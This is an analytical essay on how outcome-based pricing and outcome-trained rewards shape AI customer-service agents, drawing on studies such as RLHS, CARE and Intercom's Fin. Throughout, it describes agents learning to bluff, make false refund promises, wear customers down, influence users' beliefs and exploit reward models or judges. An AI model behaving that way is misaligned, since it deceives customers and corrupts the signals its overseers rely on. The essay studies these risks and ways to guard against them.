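In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy post, so the system loses 100 points, but he likes the later ones, and each earns 100. The system breaks even at the second step and gains overall from the third, so a horizon shorter than three steps would remove this incentive. By contrast, clickbait wins attention today but loses the user's trust later, so the system benefits from it only when the horizon is short. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is certain to remove every incentive to influence people.

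For a support or sales agent, the counting window and the period over which training adds up rewards act as the horizon. If a sales agent learned from each customer's spending over a year, sales lost because of a false promise would lower its reward, but it would also have time to gain from a customer who had come to rely on its advice and stopped comparing prices.

### When the incentive changes behaviour

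An agent gains from steering the customer only if its reward depends on how the customer reacts, and a reward can be designed without that dependence. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains a support agent that can answer, clarify or hand over, and rewards it for claims that its documents and records support, whatever the customer does next. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose excluding from the reward any effect that comes through what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a user's beliefs, though they note that the system may still change those beliefs as a side effect.

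The model also has to try a behaviour during training to learn it, so a model that never drafts a false refund promise won't learn to make one. But rarity offers limited protection. If the model writes four drafts for each of 10,000 conversations, a reply that it writes once in a thousand drafts will appear about 40 times.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that the learning process can detect, and one that the system acts on. They tested simple learners that could improve their later scores by changing their own environment. Under ordinary training, the learners did not do this. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, and many learners began changing their environment, although the reward was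 the same. These were toy problems, but a company that keeps whichever version of its agent has the best monthly resolution rate is running a similar outer loop.

Finally, enough of the harm has to fall outside the counting window. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 200 people shopped for products with hidden features by questioning one of two chatbots. The researchers had trained one on simulated ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. When the conversation ended, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, so a vendor that stopped counting then would have seen almost no difference. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. The first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rates, based on whether buyers chose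 to return the product, were 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

### Why honest service often wins anyway

A vendor could fairly reply that solving the problem is usually the surest way to satisfy a customer, and that real customers return with the same problem if it isn't solved. Participants in Liang and colleagues' study did turn against the chatbot as soon as they found out it had misled them. Backbase's cautious banking model also had a higher resolution rate than GPT-4.1.

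The reply is most convincing where customers can check the answer immediately. Someone who asks for a password reset knows within a minute whether she can log in. In the router example, if 10% rather than 50% of customers given a wrong answer left quietly, the confident answer would score 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27, less than the clarifying question, even without deductions. The reply also holds where the agent already has the right answer, as it does in most routine traffic, and where the deployer links repeat contacts across chat, email and telephone.

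Deducting complaints from the reward is a much weaker safeguard when the agent makes promises about the future or the customer doesn't come back. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* examines businesses that lose some customers through formal cancellation and others who simply stop responding. Those who stop responding leave no complaint to deduct. Reputation may not restrain the deployer either. *Why is customer service so bad?* argues that companies with few competitors can get away with alienating angry customers, and notes that respondents to one survey were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and telephone providers.

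Training compares replies to the same message, so an agent may still learn to bluff in some conversations even if honesty earns more reward on average. It can learn to answer the password question correctly and to bluff about the router. In sales, the customer may never find out that the agent misled him. If the agent had told the man in the computer shop that he needed the $1,900 laptop for writing and email, the laptop would have worked well, and he would have had no reason to return it.

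## How outcome-based pricing puts pressure on vendors

Vendors make a serious argument that outcome-based pricing is fairer to the deployer than older contracts. Sierra, a vendor of customer-service agents, argues in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that a deployer who pays per seat also pays for unused seats, and one who pays by usage pays for activity whether or not anything comes of it. Under outcome-based pricing, Sierra earns money only when its agent completes a task. Sierra concludes that its incentives and the deployer's "are aligned," because it has a reason to keep improving the agent after the sale and the deployer has a reason to send the agent as many conversations as possible.

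Eoghan McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, made the same case in *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. McCabe argued that if Intercom charged for every conversation, it would have no need to make Fin better at solving problems. Because it charges per resolution, each percentage point added to Fin's resolution rate pleases both the deployers and Intercom's own finance chief. Deployers can also save substantially at this price. By McCabe's figures, a resolution by Intercom's own staff costs $26, counting salaries, offices and benefits, and some other companies put theirs as low as $5.

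This is a good argument about the vendor and the deployer. But the customer isn't a party to their contract, so whether the contract protects her depends on how closely her interests match the deployer's.

### Where the customer's interests differ

In much of ordinary support work, the same outcome benefits the customer, the deployer and the vendor. If the agent finds the setting that stops a broadband connection from dropping, the customer gets her connection back, the deployer avoids a phone call and the vendor collects its fee.

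Refunds are less simple because the vendor's incentive depends on the deployer's refund rules. Suppose the deployer owes a customer $60. Refunding her leaves the deployer $60 poorer, but a vendor that earns $0.99 per resolution benefits when the agent pays out freely, since people who get their money back stop asking. If the deployer's rules instead send every refund to an employee, as the broadband company's do, the vendor may earn more when the agent soothes the customer with a promise than when it passes her request on.

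Sierra's list of outcomes that a deployer might pay for includes a "saved cancellation", an upsell and a cross-sell. Suppose a man asks to cancel a $30-a-month gym membership because he has hurt his knee. If the agent tells him he can freeze it for free until he recovers, and he prefers that, then he, the deployer and the vendor all gain. If the agent keeps making special offers until he gives up on cancelling, the deployer keeps his $30 a month and the vendor earns its fee, both at his expense. The vendor's and deployer's incentives align in this case, so neither has an immediate reason to stop the agent. The same is true when an agent sells a $1,900 laptop to someone who needs only the $700 one.

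The two companies' interests can also diverge. If the gym member cancels a month later anyway, the vendor may already have its fee while the deployer has gained only $30. Fin's tenfold fee for a qualified lead can create the same kind of conflict. If Fin passes a doubtful prospect to the sales team, the vendor gains while the deployer's salespeople lose an hour. For prospects whom Fin sends to sign up on their own, Intercom's price table lists $0.99, not the $9.99 on Sher's help page.

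### What one percentage point is worth

When Intercom launched its Apex model, VentureBeat reported that Fin was resolving two million queries a week at an average rate of 67%. One more percentage point would therefore add

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{0.67}\times0.01\approx29{,}850$$

resolutions a week. At $0.99 each, that is about $1.5 million a year. VentureBeat also describes the two million as conversations handled, which would make a point worth only about $1 million. The larger figure fits the company's accounts better, since two million resolutions a week would bring in $103 million a year, and VentureBeat put Fin's recurring revenue at close to $100 million.

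Almost all of the extra revenue would be profit. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, said in an interview quoted by the billing-software company Chargebee that Intercom's costs rise with the number of conversations Fin joins, not the number it resolves. Even a tenth of a point is worth about $150,000 a year, and Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company cares about changes of that size.

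Deployers have even more at stake. If an employee would otherwise have handled each of those 29,850 conversations, at $5 to $26 each, one point saves deployers $8 million to $40 million a year in staff time. Some of that saving comes from customers who gave up, since they take up no staff time unless they come back.

The vendor's costs create a separate pressure, towards short conversations. McCabe said that Intercom set its price below the $1.21 it expected a resolution to cost because it liked the look of $0.99, and it lost money on each resolution at first. With a price $p$, a resolution rate $R$ and an average running cost $c$ per conversation, the vendor's profit on a conversation is

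$$pR-c$$

If the $1.21 assumed a resolution rate of 35%, roughly the rate Reid gives for the launch, each conversation cost about $0.42 (0.35 × $1.21), and Fin would break even at a resolution rate of about 43%. At 67%, it would earn $0.24 per conversation even if the underlying models had not become cheaper. They did, and VentureBeat reports that Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as the leading general-purpose models.

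The $0.99 fee is the same for a one-line answer and for twenty minutes of troubleshooting. Spending another ten cents on a conversation therefore pays off only if it raises the chance of a counted resolution by about ten percentage points. Checking an answer against the customer's account might cost that much on a slow, expensive model. If the check catches a false promise that the customer would have believed, the vendor has spent the ten cents and may also lose the fee.

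This pressure weakens as models get cheaper. Reid said that Intercom puts the resolution rate ahead of cost. But according to Chargebee, Tommy Bettles, who runs financial planning at Intercom, said that product managers now see what each feature costs to run and may use a cheaper model for a minor one. McCabe has considered charging more, perhaps $1.99 to $4.99, for resolutions that save an employee an hour or longer, which would make it more profitable to work longer on hard problems.

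### From the price to the agent's replies

Intercom's executives have publicly described much of how outcome-based pricing shapes the development of its agent, Fin. O'Reilly told Stripe, which handles Fin's billing, that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". Cahill's *How Intercom cracked outcome-based pricing with Fin.ai* quotes O'Reilly as saying that everyone from sales to research now works on getting Fin into more conversations and making it more effective in them. Reid calls the share of conversations resolved the company's "North Star" and says that a steady programme of A/B-tested changes has raised that share by about a percentage point a month.

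Intercom charges by the outcome and also trains its own model, Apex. VentureBeat reports that Intercom built reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes" and aimed to teach the model to tell a solved problem from a customer who is still frustrated. VentureBeat does not say whether the training counted a customer's silence as success.

Nobody in these accounts says that individual bonuses depend on the resolution rate, though they might. The link between a higher rate and misled customers is also inferred. VentureBeat gives some evidence against that link, reporting that Apex produced 65% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

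Competition for customers also gives vendors a reason to raise their resolution rates. Deployers often try several vendors' agents before they buy, and O'Reilly says Fin wins all of these trials against its main competitors. If deployers chose an agent by its resolution rate, even a vendor that charged per seat would want a high one. Under outcome-based pricing, the vendor also earns more for each percentage point the rate rises after the deployer has signed.

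### Rewarding one task among several

Economists studied this problem in human work long before anyone sold AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. (The "agent" in the title is the worker, not software.) In one of their examples, a homeowner can easily measure whether a remodeling contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

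Suppose the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured care, and the contractor must divide their attention between care and speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Up to that amount, the contractor doesn't mind how the time is divided and will follow the owner's wishes. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns the contractor more than an hour spent on care, so all the attention goes to speed and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the owner can measure speed and the contractor would respond to the money.

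When the two tasks compete less completely, some bonus may be worthwhile. If the worker does some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, and the employer can measure the other task exactly, their formula for the best rate of pay $\alpha$ on the measured task reduces to

$$\alpha=B_1-\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}\,B_2$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of work on closing conversations is worth $5 to the deployer and displaces half a unit of work on accuracy, which is worth $6 a unit. The best rate is then $5 − 0.5 × $6 = $2. If accuracy were worth $10 a unit, the best rate would be zero.

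This model fits a vendor's engineering team fairly well, since months spent getting more conversations closed can't be spent checking answers against account records. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), a Nobel lecture, describes a second version of the problem that is closer to steering. In this version, the measure rises both with the work the employer wants and with "manipulation" that is worth nothing to the employer, as a resolution count does.

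A simple choice of costs shows how much this matters. Let $e$ units of real work cost the worker $e^2/2$ and $m$ units of manipulation cost $km^2/2$, so that a small $k$ means cheap manipulation. A worker who earns $\alpha$ for each measured unit does $\alpha$ units of real work and $\alpha/k$ of manipulation. If each unit of real work is worth 1 to the employer, the two sides' total gain is

$$\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2k}$$

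which is highest at $\alpha=k/(1+k)$. If manipulation costs as much as real work, the employer should pay half of what the work is worth. If it costs a quarter as much, the employer should pay a fifth.

In both versions, the employer lowers the rate because the neglect or manipulation hurts the employer. A deployer loses money when its agent gives wrong answers that customers later complain about. But it may lose nothing when the agent talks a customer out of a cancellation they were entitled to, and then it has no reason in the model to pay less for that outcome. The contract that best serves the vendor and the deployer can still lead the agent to treat customers badly.

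### What commissions did to human salespeople

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) tested the theory at a large drug company in an emerging market, which they persuaded to change how it paid its salespeople. The old plan paid a fixed bonus when a salesperson's territory reached its quarterly quota. The new one paid a commission on every sale beyond a lower quota, which the researchers set so that reaching the old quota would bring the same pay. Across 458 territories and three years of monthly data, the commission raised sales productivity by about 24%. But salespeople gave less attention than they had under the bonus to tasks that didn't directly add to counted sales.

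Visits to doctors were this kind of work: salespeople explained how well the drugs worked and left technical literature, but the company couldn't trace a sale back to a particular doctor. Visits to pharmacies were mostly spent persuading the owner to stock more, and they produced orders that counted immediately. The bonus plan, however, gave salespeople more reason to shift sales between periods. The study compares sales before and after the switch, so other changes at the time may explain part of the 24%.

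Shifting sales in time can be expensive. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a business-software company whose commission rate rose as a salesperson's sales accumulated. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal benefited them, which cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, reports that the data covered nearly 8,000 deals, averaging around $350,000 each, by 412 salespeople over seven years. Kwak points out that the plan might still have been worth having if it made people work harder. A reader with 25 years in the trade replied that managers, who have to approve such discounts, cause most of the rush at the end of a quarter.

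The gaming in Larkin's study lowered the prices buyers paid, but distorted incentives can also hurt customers, as they did at the US bank Wells Fargo. According to CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2016), a notice from the US consumer-finance regulator, employees under pressure from sales targets and incentive pay secretly opened accounts for existing customers. In its own analysis, the bank identified more than two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. A second US regulator, OCC (2016), also cited the bank's sales goals and incentive pay, in findings that the bank neither admitted nor denied.

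To guard against empty accounts, some of Wells Fargo's incentives required a deposit soon after a new account opened. According to the consent order, CFPB (2016), employees got round this by briefly moving money from customers' authorised accounts into the new ones. The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 people for improper sales practices. Holmström cites estimates that the accounts earned the bank only $2.6 million and cost customers about $2.50 each.

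The case shows that a large company can pay for a count for a long time while the count becomes less and less connected to anything the company values. It doesn't show how often an AI vendor would let its agent mislead people, because these employees knew that the customers hadn't agreed.

### Seats, conversations and tokens

Older pricing models also create distortions. A vendor that charges per seat loses revenue when its AI works well, because the deployer needs fewer employees. Stripe gives the example of a company that might go from 1,000 customer-service staff to 200. Sierra suggests that deployers ask such a vendor how much their seat bill will shrink. Deployers told Intercom that a fee per conversation would in effect make them pay twice whenever Fin failed, once for its attempt and once for the employee who took over. A vendor that charges per token earns more when its agent is wordy.

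| Price per | The vendor earns more when | Likely distortion | Extra income from a false answer that the customer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | The deployer employs more people | The vendor holds back automation | None |
| Conversation | Customers write more often | The vendor has less reason to solve a problem the first time | None, and a second fee if the customer has to start again |
| Token | The agent reads and writes more text | Long answers and unnecessary steps | None, and less text if the conversation ends early |
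| Counted outcome | More conversations meet the counting rule | The agent closes conversations too early and avoids unpaid escalations | The full fee |

In the router example, a confident guess quietly ended 59 of every 100 conversations, while a clarifying question solved the problem in 35. At $0.99 per resolution with no deductions, the guess earns the vendor $58 and the question $35. Under a fee per conversation, both earn the same, so the vendor gains nothing by guessing. McCabe objects to such a fee because the vendor also gains nothing directly from the 35 real solutions.

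A vendor paid per conversation still has a reason to improve, because deployers can switch to a better agent, so McCabe's claim that it has no need to improve is too strong. The threat of switching is probably better at making vendors improve than at keeping them honest, because deployers can see a low resolution rate on a dashboard much more easily than they can see false resolutions. Anyone who thinks the threat is too weak to keep a vendor paid per conversation improving should therefore also doubt that it will keep a vendor paid by outcome honest.

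Many contracts mix these models. Sierra itself suggests charging by the conversation when an agent only greets and routes customers. According to Intercom, Fin counts an outcome on the phone when a call ends after the caller has asked a question and received at least one answer. This is close to charging per call.

### What holds vendors back

A deployer whose customers are angry can end the contract, and Intercom also risks having to pay out. Cahill reports that it offers unhappy deployers their money back within 90 days, and pays up to $1 million to those in a special programme if Fin misses agreed performance targets. This protects deployers from an agent that doesn't work. But if the target is a resolution rate, Intercom has to pay when the count of resolutions is too low, not when it is false. The guarantee also creates a threshold, as a salesperson's quota does, so the last tenth of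 a point before the target is worth far more than $150,000 to Intercom.

According to Fin's pricing page, deployers can also set a hard limit on how many outcomes they pay for, but this doesn't affect which conversations count as outcomes. Deductions for returning customers reduce the vendor's gain from a bad answer, but only when Fin can recognise that a customer has returned.

Reputation matters to companies that want to keep selling for years. Holmström judges that the damage to Wells Fargo's reputation was by far the greatest harm the bank suffered from the scandal, greater than the $185 million in penalties. The risk of that damage hadn't stopped the practice, perhaps because customers easily overlook a loss of $2.50. They may miss a slightly misleading support answer just as easily.

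A later change to Fin's pricing removed part of the pressure. On March 12, 2026, the company began billing for "outcomes" instead of resolutions because, according to Fin (2026), resolutions did not cover the value of multi-step work and transfers. Deployers can write a Procedure, a set of steps for Fin to follow in a certain kind of case, and can have it end with a handoff to an employee. If Fin completes the steps, the deployer now pays $0.99 for that handoff, the same as for a resolution.

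For example, a customer may dispute a card charge that only an employee can reverse. Before the change, the vendor earned $0.99 if Fin told her something reassuring and she left, but nothing if Fin collected the details and handed the case over. With a suitable Procedure, the vendor now earns $0.99 either way. It also has a reason to have Fin hand over promptly, because it loses the fee if the customer explicitly asks for a human first.

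The deployer pays for this handoff twice, in the fee and in the employee's time, as deployers had feared would happen under a price per conversation. It can avoid the fee by putting the handoff into its general escalation rules, which remain free, but then the vendor again earns nothing for handing the case over. Fin's default escalations are also free. They cover the questions that Fin can't answer and that no one wrote a Procedure for, and a confident bluff gains the most on those questions.

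The change also left the definition of the resolution rate unchanged, so a paid handoff still counts against the rate. If the company keeps choosing between versions of Fin by that rate, a version that hands over more disputed charges could earn just as much and still lose the A/B test.

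## How outcomes become a training signal in published systems

To train an agent on outcomes, a developer has to turn records of what customers did into a score for what the agent wrote. Published systems do this in roughly the same steps, but most replace the customers' behaviour with something easier to measure before training starts.

### From a conversation log to a score

The log has to contain everything the agent could see when it wrote each message, including its instructions and tool results, because the same reply can be right under one refund policy and wrong under another. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers store the policy in force with each conversation and judge the agent by that version. Logs also contain more of some problems than others. In an early sample from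 Keeta, one type of problem accounted for 37.8% of conversations, so the researchers drew their first training set more evenly across regions and problems. Some conversations never enter the training set. Fin, for instance, excludes those from existing deployers that host their data in the EU or Australia.

The developer then matches each conversation to a later outcome. A longer wait gives a more accurate label, but by then the agent, the prices and the policies may have changed. Most developers compromise on a fixed time window. Many labels are also missing, because customers often leave without saying whether the answer worked. Fergal Reid, Fin's chief AI officer, estimated in a February 2026 interview on the podcast Chain of Thought that about 30% to 40% of the time, customers confirm that an answer worked.

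When the outcome that matters is rare, developers usually train on a more common one. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta on clicks because purchases were too sparse. Suppose 100,000 people see an ad, 3% of them click and one click in fifty leads to a purchase. The 3,000 clicks have a random error of about 2%, while the 60 purchases have an error of about 13%. If the developer compared two such ads, it could detect a 10% difference in clicks but not in purchases.

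Outcomes also depend on the customer. A shopper who asks where to enter a discount code will probably buy regardless of the agent's reply, while one who asks whether a laptop is worth $1,900 may not. Training on raw sales could therefore reward replies about discount codes that did little to cause the sale. The developer needs to know how much a reply changed the chance of a sale, but the log records each customer's response to only one reply. The most reliable solution is to choose between replies at random and compare their average outcomes. An easier one is to compare outcomes from similar cases. Jiang and colleagues at Meta did this with past ads for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience.

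A long conversation usually produces a single outcome, so the developer must also decide which turns deserve credit for it. The simplest choice is to give every turn the final score, but then one bad reply can lower the score of eleven good ones, and such errors average out only over a great many conversations. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate score for each turn. The CARE researchers instead look for the first turn where the agent went wrong.

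### Two ways to train on the score

Reinforcement learning requires scores for new replies, but logged outcomes exist only for replies that customers saw. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the outcome from the text.

Meta's reward model learned from pairs of ad texts. In each pair, the preferred text was the one with the higher click rate (clicks per view). The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

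$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the context, such as the advertiser's original text, $y_w$ is the preferred version and $y_l$ is the other. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives each version a score $r_\phi$. The left-hand side is the predicted probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$, and training adjusts $\phi$ to make that probability high across the recorded pairs. A one-point lead in score corresponds to a probability of 73%. The method uses only the order within each pair, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's click rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

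They then trained the writing model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\big]$$

where $y$ is a text that the model writes, $\pi_\theta$ stands for its current probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for its probabilities before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty limits how far the model can go in exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The researchers added the second because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

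Several customer-service systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares replies to the same message. The model writes $G$ replies, and reply $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training then raises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

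The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of reply $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2, so that a larger change in one step does not improve the training objective.

In the earlier router example, suppose the model drafts one confident guess, one clarifying question and two escalations, and a reward model correctly predicts their resolution chances as 0.59, 0.35, 0 and 0. The average is 0.235 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.25, so the advantages are 1.42, 0.46, −0.94 and −0.94. The update favours the guess about three times as strongly as the question. Dividing by $s$ also means the update would be just as strong if all four predictions were a tenth as large, so a reward model's small errors can have a large effect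 on the update when the replies score almost the same.

### Comparing the new agent with the old one

A reward model only predicts what customers will do, so developers usually finish by testing on live traffic. Reid told Chain of Thought that results in production can contradict any offline test, however carefully his team builds it. For example, Fin gets more resolutions, including confirmed ones, when it replies more slowly, perhaps because customers think it has worked harder. Longer answers take longer to write, so they can seem better when the improvement actually came from the delay.

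At a resolution rate of about 67%, a test needs roughly 3.5 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 percentage points. Fin has enough traffic for this, and its test of replacing GPT with Claude covered several million interactions. Most deployers have too little traffic and can miss quite large changes.

### Ads that learn from clicks and an agent that only hangs up

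Meta's AdLlama, a model trained on ad clicks to suggest new versions of advertisers' text, is the clearest published case of training on what people did. From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate curated ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations.

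More clicks could come from clearer ads or from more misleading ones. Advertisers had to select each text before anyone saw it, a safeguard that a live support agent lacks. The researchers trained the model once on old data, so it never learned from clicks on its own ads. They suggest using the same method for customer-support agents, with resolution rates or satisfaction scores in place of clicks.

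Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, trained a model on sales, but it never speaks to the customer. It reads the transcript of a salesperson's call as it happens and decides whether to wait or quit. Waiting has no effect on the call, so a recording already shows what would have happened if the agent had waited. This removes the problem of customers who would have bought anyway. The researchers define the payoff as

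$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1}w_t+q_\tau\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the moment at which the agent quits and $w_t$ is the reward for waiting at moment $t$, a negative number that reflects what the salesperson could have earned on another call. The final reward $q_\tau$ is the profit from the sale if the agent stays long enough for it, and zero if it quits first. For a past call that failed, the best choice was therefore to quit at the first opportunity. For one that ended in a sale, it was to stay, provided that the profit exceeded the cost of the time. Manzoor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to imitate these choices, because they considered reinforcement learning unstable and expensive for large language models.

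The data came from 11,627 calls made by a European telecommunications company in one month. On calls held back from training, an agent that could end a call after 60 or 90 seconds preserved 130 of 132 sales and cut total call time by 36%. Using that time for new calls would raise expected sales by 33%. A version that could also end a call after 30 seconds cut call time by 54% and raised expected sales by 37%. These gains are projections from recorded calls, so a live trial could turn out differently. The agent never speaks, so it can't deceive anyone, but it may cut off a few people who would have bought.

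### Fin Apex

Fin talks to customers, and its training reward probably includes resolution outcomes. In the February interview, before Apex replaced Claude as the model that writes Fin's main answers, Reid described how his team trained Fin's smaller models. They built a "resolution model" that estimates whether an answer has solved the problem, as a stand-in for the customer's own response. The reward combines this estimate with checks on length and bullet points and evaluations by other language models. The team trains the model offline, not during live conversations, and then runs an A/B test.

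Few details of Apex's training are public. Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck* describes the approach as applying a large reinforcement-learning programme to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The AI group's page on Fin lists GRPO among its methods. VentureBeat also reported that the training used resolution outcomes, so Apex 1.0 probably learned from something like the resolution model Reid described. Whether that model treats silence as success matters a great deal, as the router example showed.

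The company told VentureBeat that Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%. Apex also replied at least 0.6 seconds faster than the others. Slower replies tend to raise Fin's resolution rate, so Apex's speed can't explain its lead. But Apex's average gain over the model it replaced, Sonnet 4.0, may be smaller than the seven points at the gaming company. *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck* reports that neither Opus 4.5 nor the newer Sonnets outperformed Sonnet 4.0 on Fin's main task. If those tests measured the same thing as the company's figures, Sonnet 4.0 resolved at least 71.1% of issues and Apex added at most two points.

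Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. If Apex 1.0 had 35 confirmed resolutions per hundred conversations, Apex 2.0 would have about 38. These results are better evidence of improvement than a higher total resolution rate would be, because confirmed resolutions exclude customers who silently gave up, and a model that gave more unsupported answers would be unlikely to produce fewer hallucinations.

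Reid's team also uses confirmed resolutions when deciding whether to release a model. Assumed resolutions should rise, confirmed ones must not fall, and the ratio between them should stay roughly constant. Reid said this was to avoid "building a deflection machine". Suppose the old version gets 35 confirmed and 30 assumed resolutions per hundred conversations, and the new one gets 35 and 36. The total has risen by six, but the number of customers who said the answer helped has not, so the team should be suspicious. This check can catch an agent that wears customers down. It is much less likely to catch false reassurance, because the broadband customer might well have thanked the agent for promising her a refund.

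### Outcomes as a test for new versions

Jiang and colleagues, who developed CARE, considered rewarding customer satisfaction but decided against it. Most customers never rate the conversation, those who do rate it only at the end, and a low score may reflect a late courier or bad food. Customers also can't rate replies that the model produces only in training. The team rejected scores from language-model judges as well, because a model in training can learn to exploit them.

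One published system trains its agent on corrected mistakes. An external AI model continuously inspects the agent's live conversations. A poor rating can flag a conversation for review but can't by itself establish that the agent failed. If the agent was at fault, rather than a tool or a badly written policy, the system cuts the conversation at the agent's first wrong decision. Another model then proposes the smallest correction supported by the information available at that moment. In one example, the order system showed only that a courier had not collected the food, but the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing it. The correction can remove that claim but can't add an order status that arrived later.

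The agent then writes a new reply at the same point. A frozen copy of the same model, which is also given the diagnosis and the correction, computes probabilities for each fragment of that reply, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards the copy's. Simpler methods did badly on the small set of corrections. When the researchers used preference training, with the correction as the preferred reply and the mistake as the rejected one, the agent learned to hand customers to a human immediately. It passed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method they chose.

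Before release, each version goes through simulated conversations in which a refund counts only if the agent actually issues it, not if it just tells the customer it has. The version must then perform well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, the model it is meant to replace, and a person must approve it. Over five rounds of training, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. In live use across seven regions, customer satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and was 0.3 and 1.7 points above it for the last two versions. Customers' reactions helped decide which versions Keeta released, but the training never rewarded the agent for a good rating.

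*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes a similar division of labour in an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. Its developers, at the company T-Tech, count the conversations that close without a human but point out that a closed conversation isn't necessarily a resolved one. They didn't want to copy employees' replies either, because employees can see records that the agent can't. An automated checker could verify only 74.8% of the 8,680 factual claims in past replies. For replies that contain text, the reward is

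$$R=\min\big(1,\;p\,(0.3+0.7\,c)+r_{\text{ret}}\big)\,w_{\text{rule}}\,w_{\text{traj}}$$

$p$ measures how far the evidence the agent retrieved supports its factual claims, and $c$ measures how much of the employee's verified information the reply covers, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. The term $r_{\text{ret}}$ is a small bonus for looking things up, which also depends on $p$. The last two factors reduce the reward when the agent breaks a rule, misses the customer's need or produces something malformed or far too long. Ignoring the bonus and penalties, a fully supported reply that covers half of the verified information earns 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. A reply whose only claim is an unsupported promise of a refund earns nothing, even if it pleases the customer.

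The reward needs both $p$ and $c$. In an earlier test that rewarded coverage alone, a judge flagged 76.7% of the agent's text answers for hallucinations. Rewarding support alone reduced this to 24.8%, but the agent met the customer's need in only 61.8% of cases, down from 86.8%. With the final reward, the judge flagged 8.6% of answers, and the agent met the customer's need in 71.5% of cases.

The developers then ran two randomised live tests. The first compared five agents over nine days with 19,118 customers. The existing scripted bot closed 63.3% of conversations without a human, the final agent 84.4% and GPT-5.5 85.2%. The developers chose the final agent because they wanted an in-house model to control costs, and it closed more conversations and made fewer critical errors than the two in-house alternatives. One of these alternatives had received extra reward for resembling employees'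 standard answers. A judge preferred its answers in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but it closed only 78.6% of conversations.

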